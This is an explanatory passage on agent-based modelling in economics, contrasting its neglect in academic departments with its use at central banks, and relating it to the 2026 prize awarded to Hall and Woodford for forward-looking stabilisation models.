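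The separation is much sharper in university departments. Farmer reports that economics departments in the United States have essentially no agent-based modellers, and that the leading journals almost never publish their work. He is describing how his own field is treated, but his account fits Axtell and Farmer's survey, which describes how little mainstream economists use the method. The survey itself is an exception, since it appeared by an editor's invitation in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, one of the profession's main journals.

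Part of the reason is practical. A detailed ABM takes a lot of programming and data collection. Thirteen people wrote Farmer's model of the housing market in Washington, DC, and economists seldom work in teams of that size. According to Farmer, agent-based modellers need large teams to beat the standard models, but cannot get the money for large teams until they have beaten those models.

Central banks have been more open to ABMs. According to Farmer, those of England, Italy, Hungary and Spain use them to study housing policy, and the Bank of Canada consults one alongside its conventional models when it sets monetary policy. INET Oxford describes a survey of such work co-written by staff of five central banks. One reason it gives for the interest is that an ABM can show how a policy affects different groups of households as well as the national totals. A bank can also use an ABM for one question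 without abandoning its other models, whereas an academic usually has to build a career on one method.

The main models in monetary policy still have forward-looking agents. In October 2026 Robert Hall and Michael Woodford won the economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel for their work on the microeconomic foundations of stabilisation policy, which aims to smooth out booms and slumps. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2026) explains in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026* that governments in the 1970s relied on statistical links between totals such as inflation and output. Their policies failed to reduce unemployment and led to uncontrolled inflation, much as in the example of the 6% policy. Hall and Woodford helped to replace those links with models of individual households and firms that look ahead, so a central bank can influence them now by announcing what it will do later.

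Agent-based modellers also start from individual households and firms, and they share the Academy's distrust of links between totals. They doubt that real people look as far ahead as people in mainstream models do, and some mainstream economists share this doubt. Moll quotes Woodford himself, who in 2013 wanted to replace rational expectations with "some weaker restriction" that would still keep people's beliefs reasonably close to reality.
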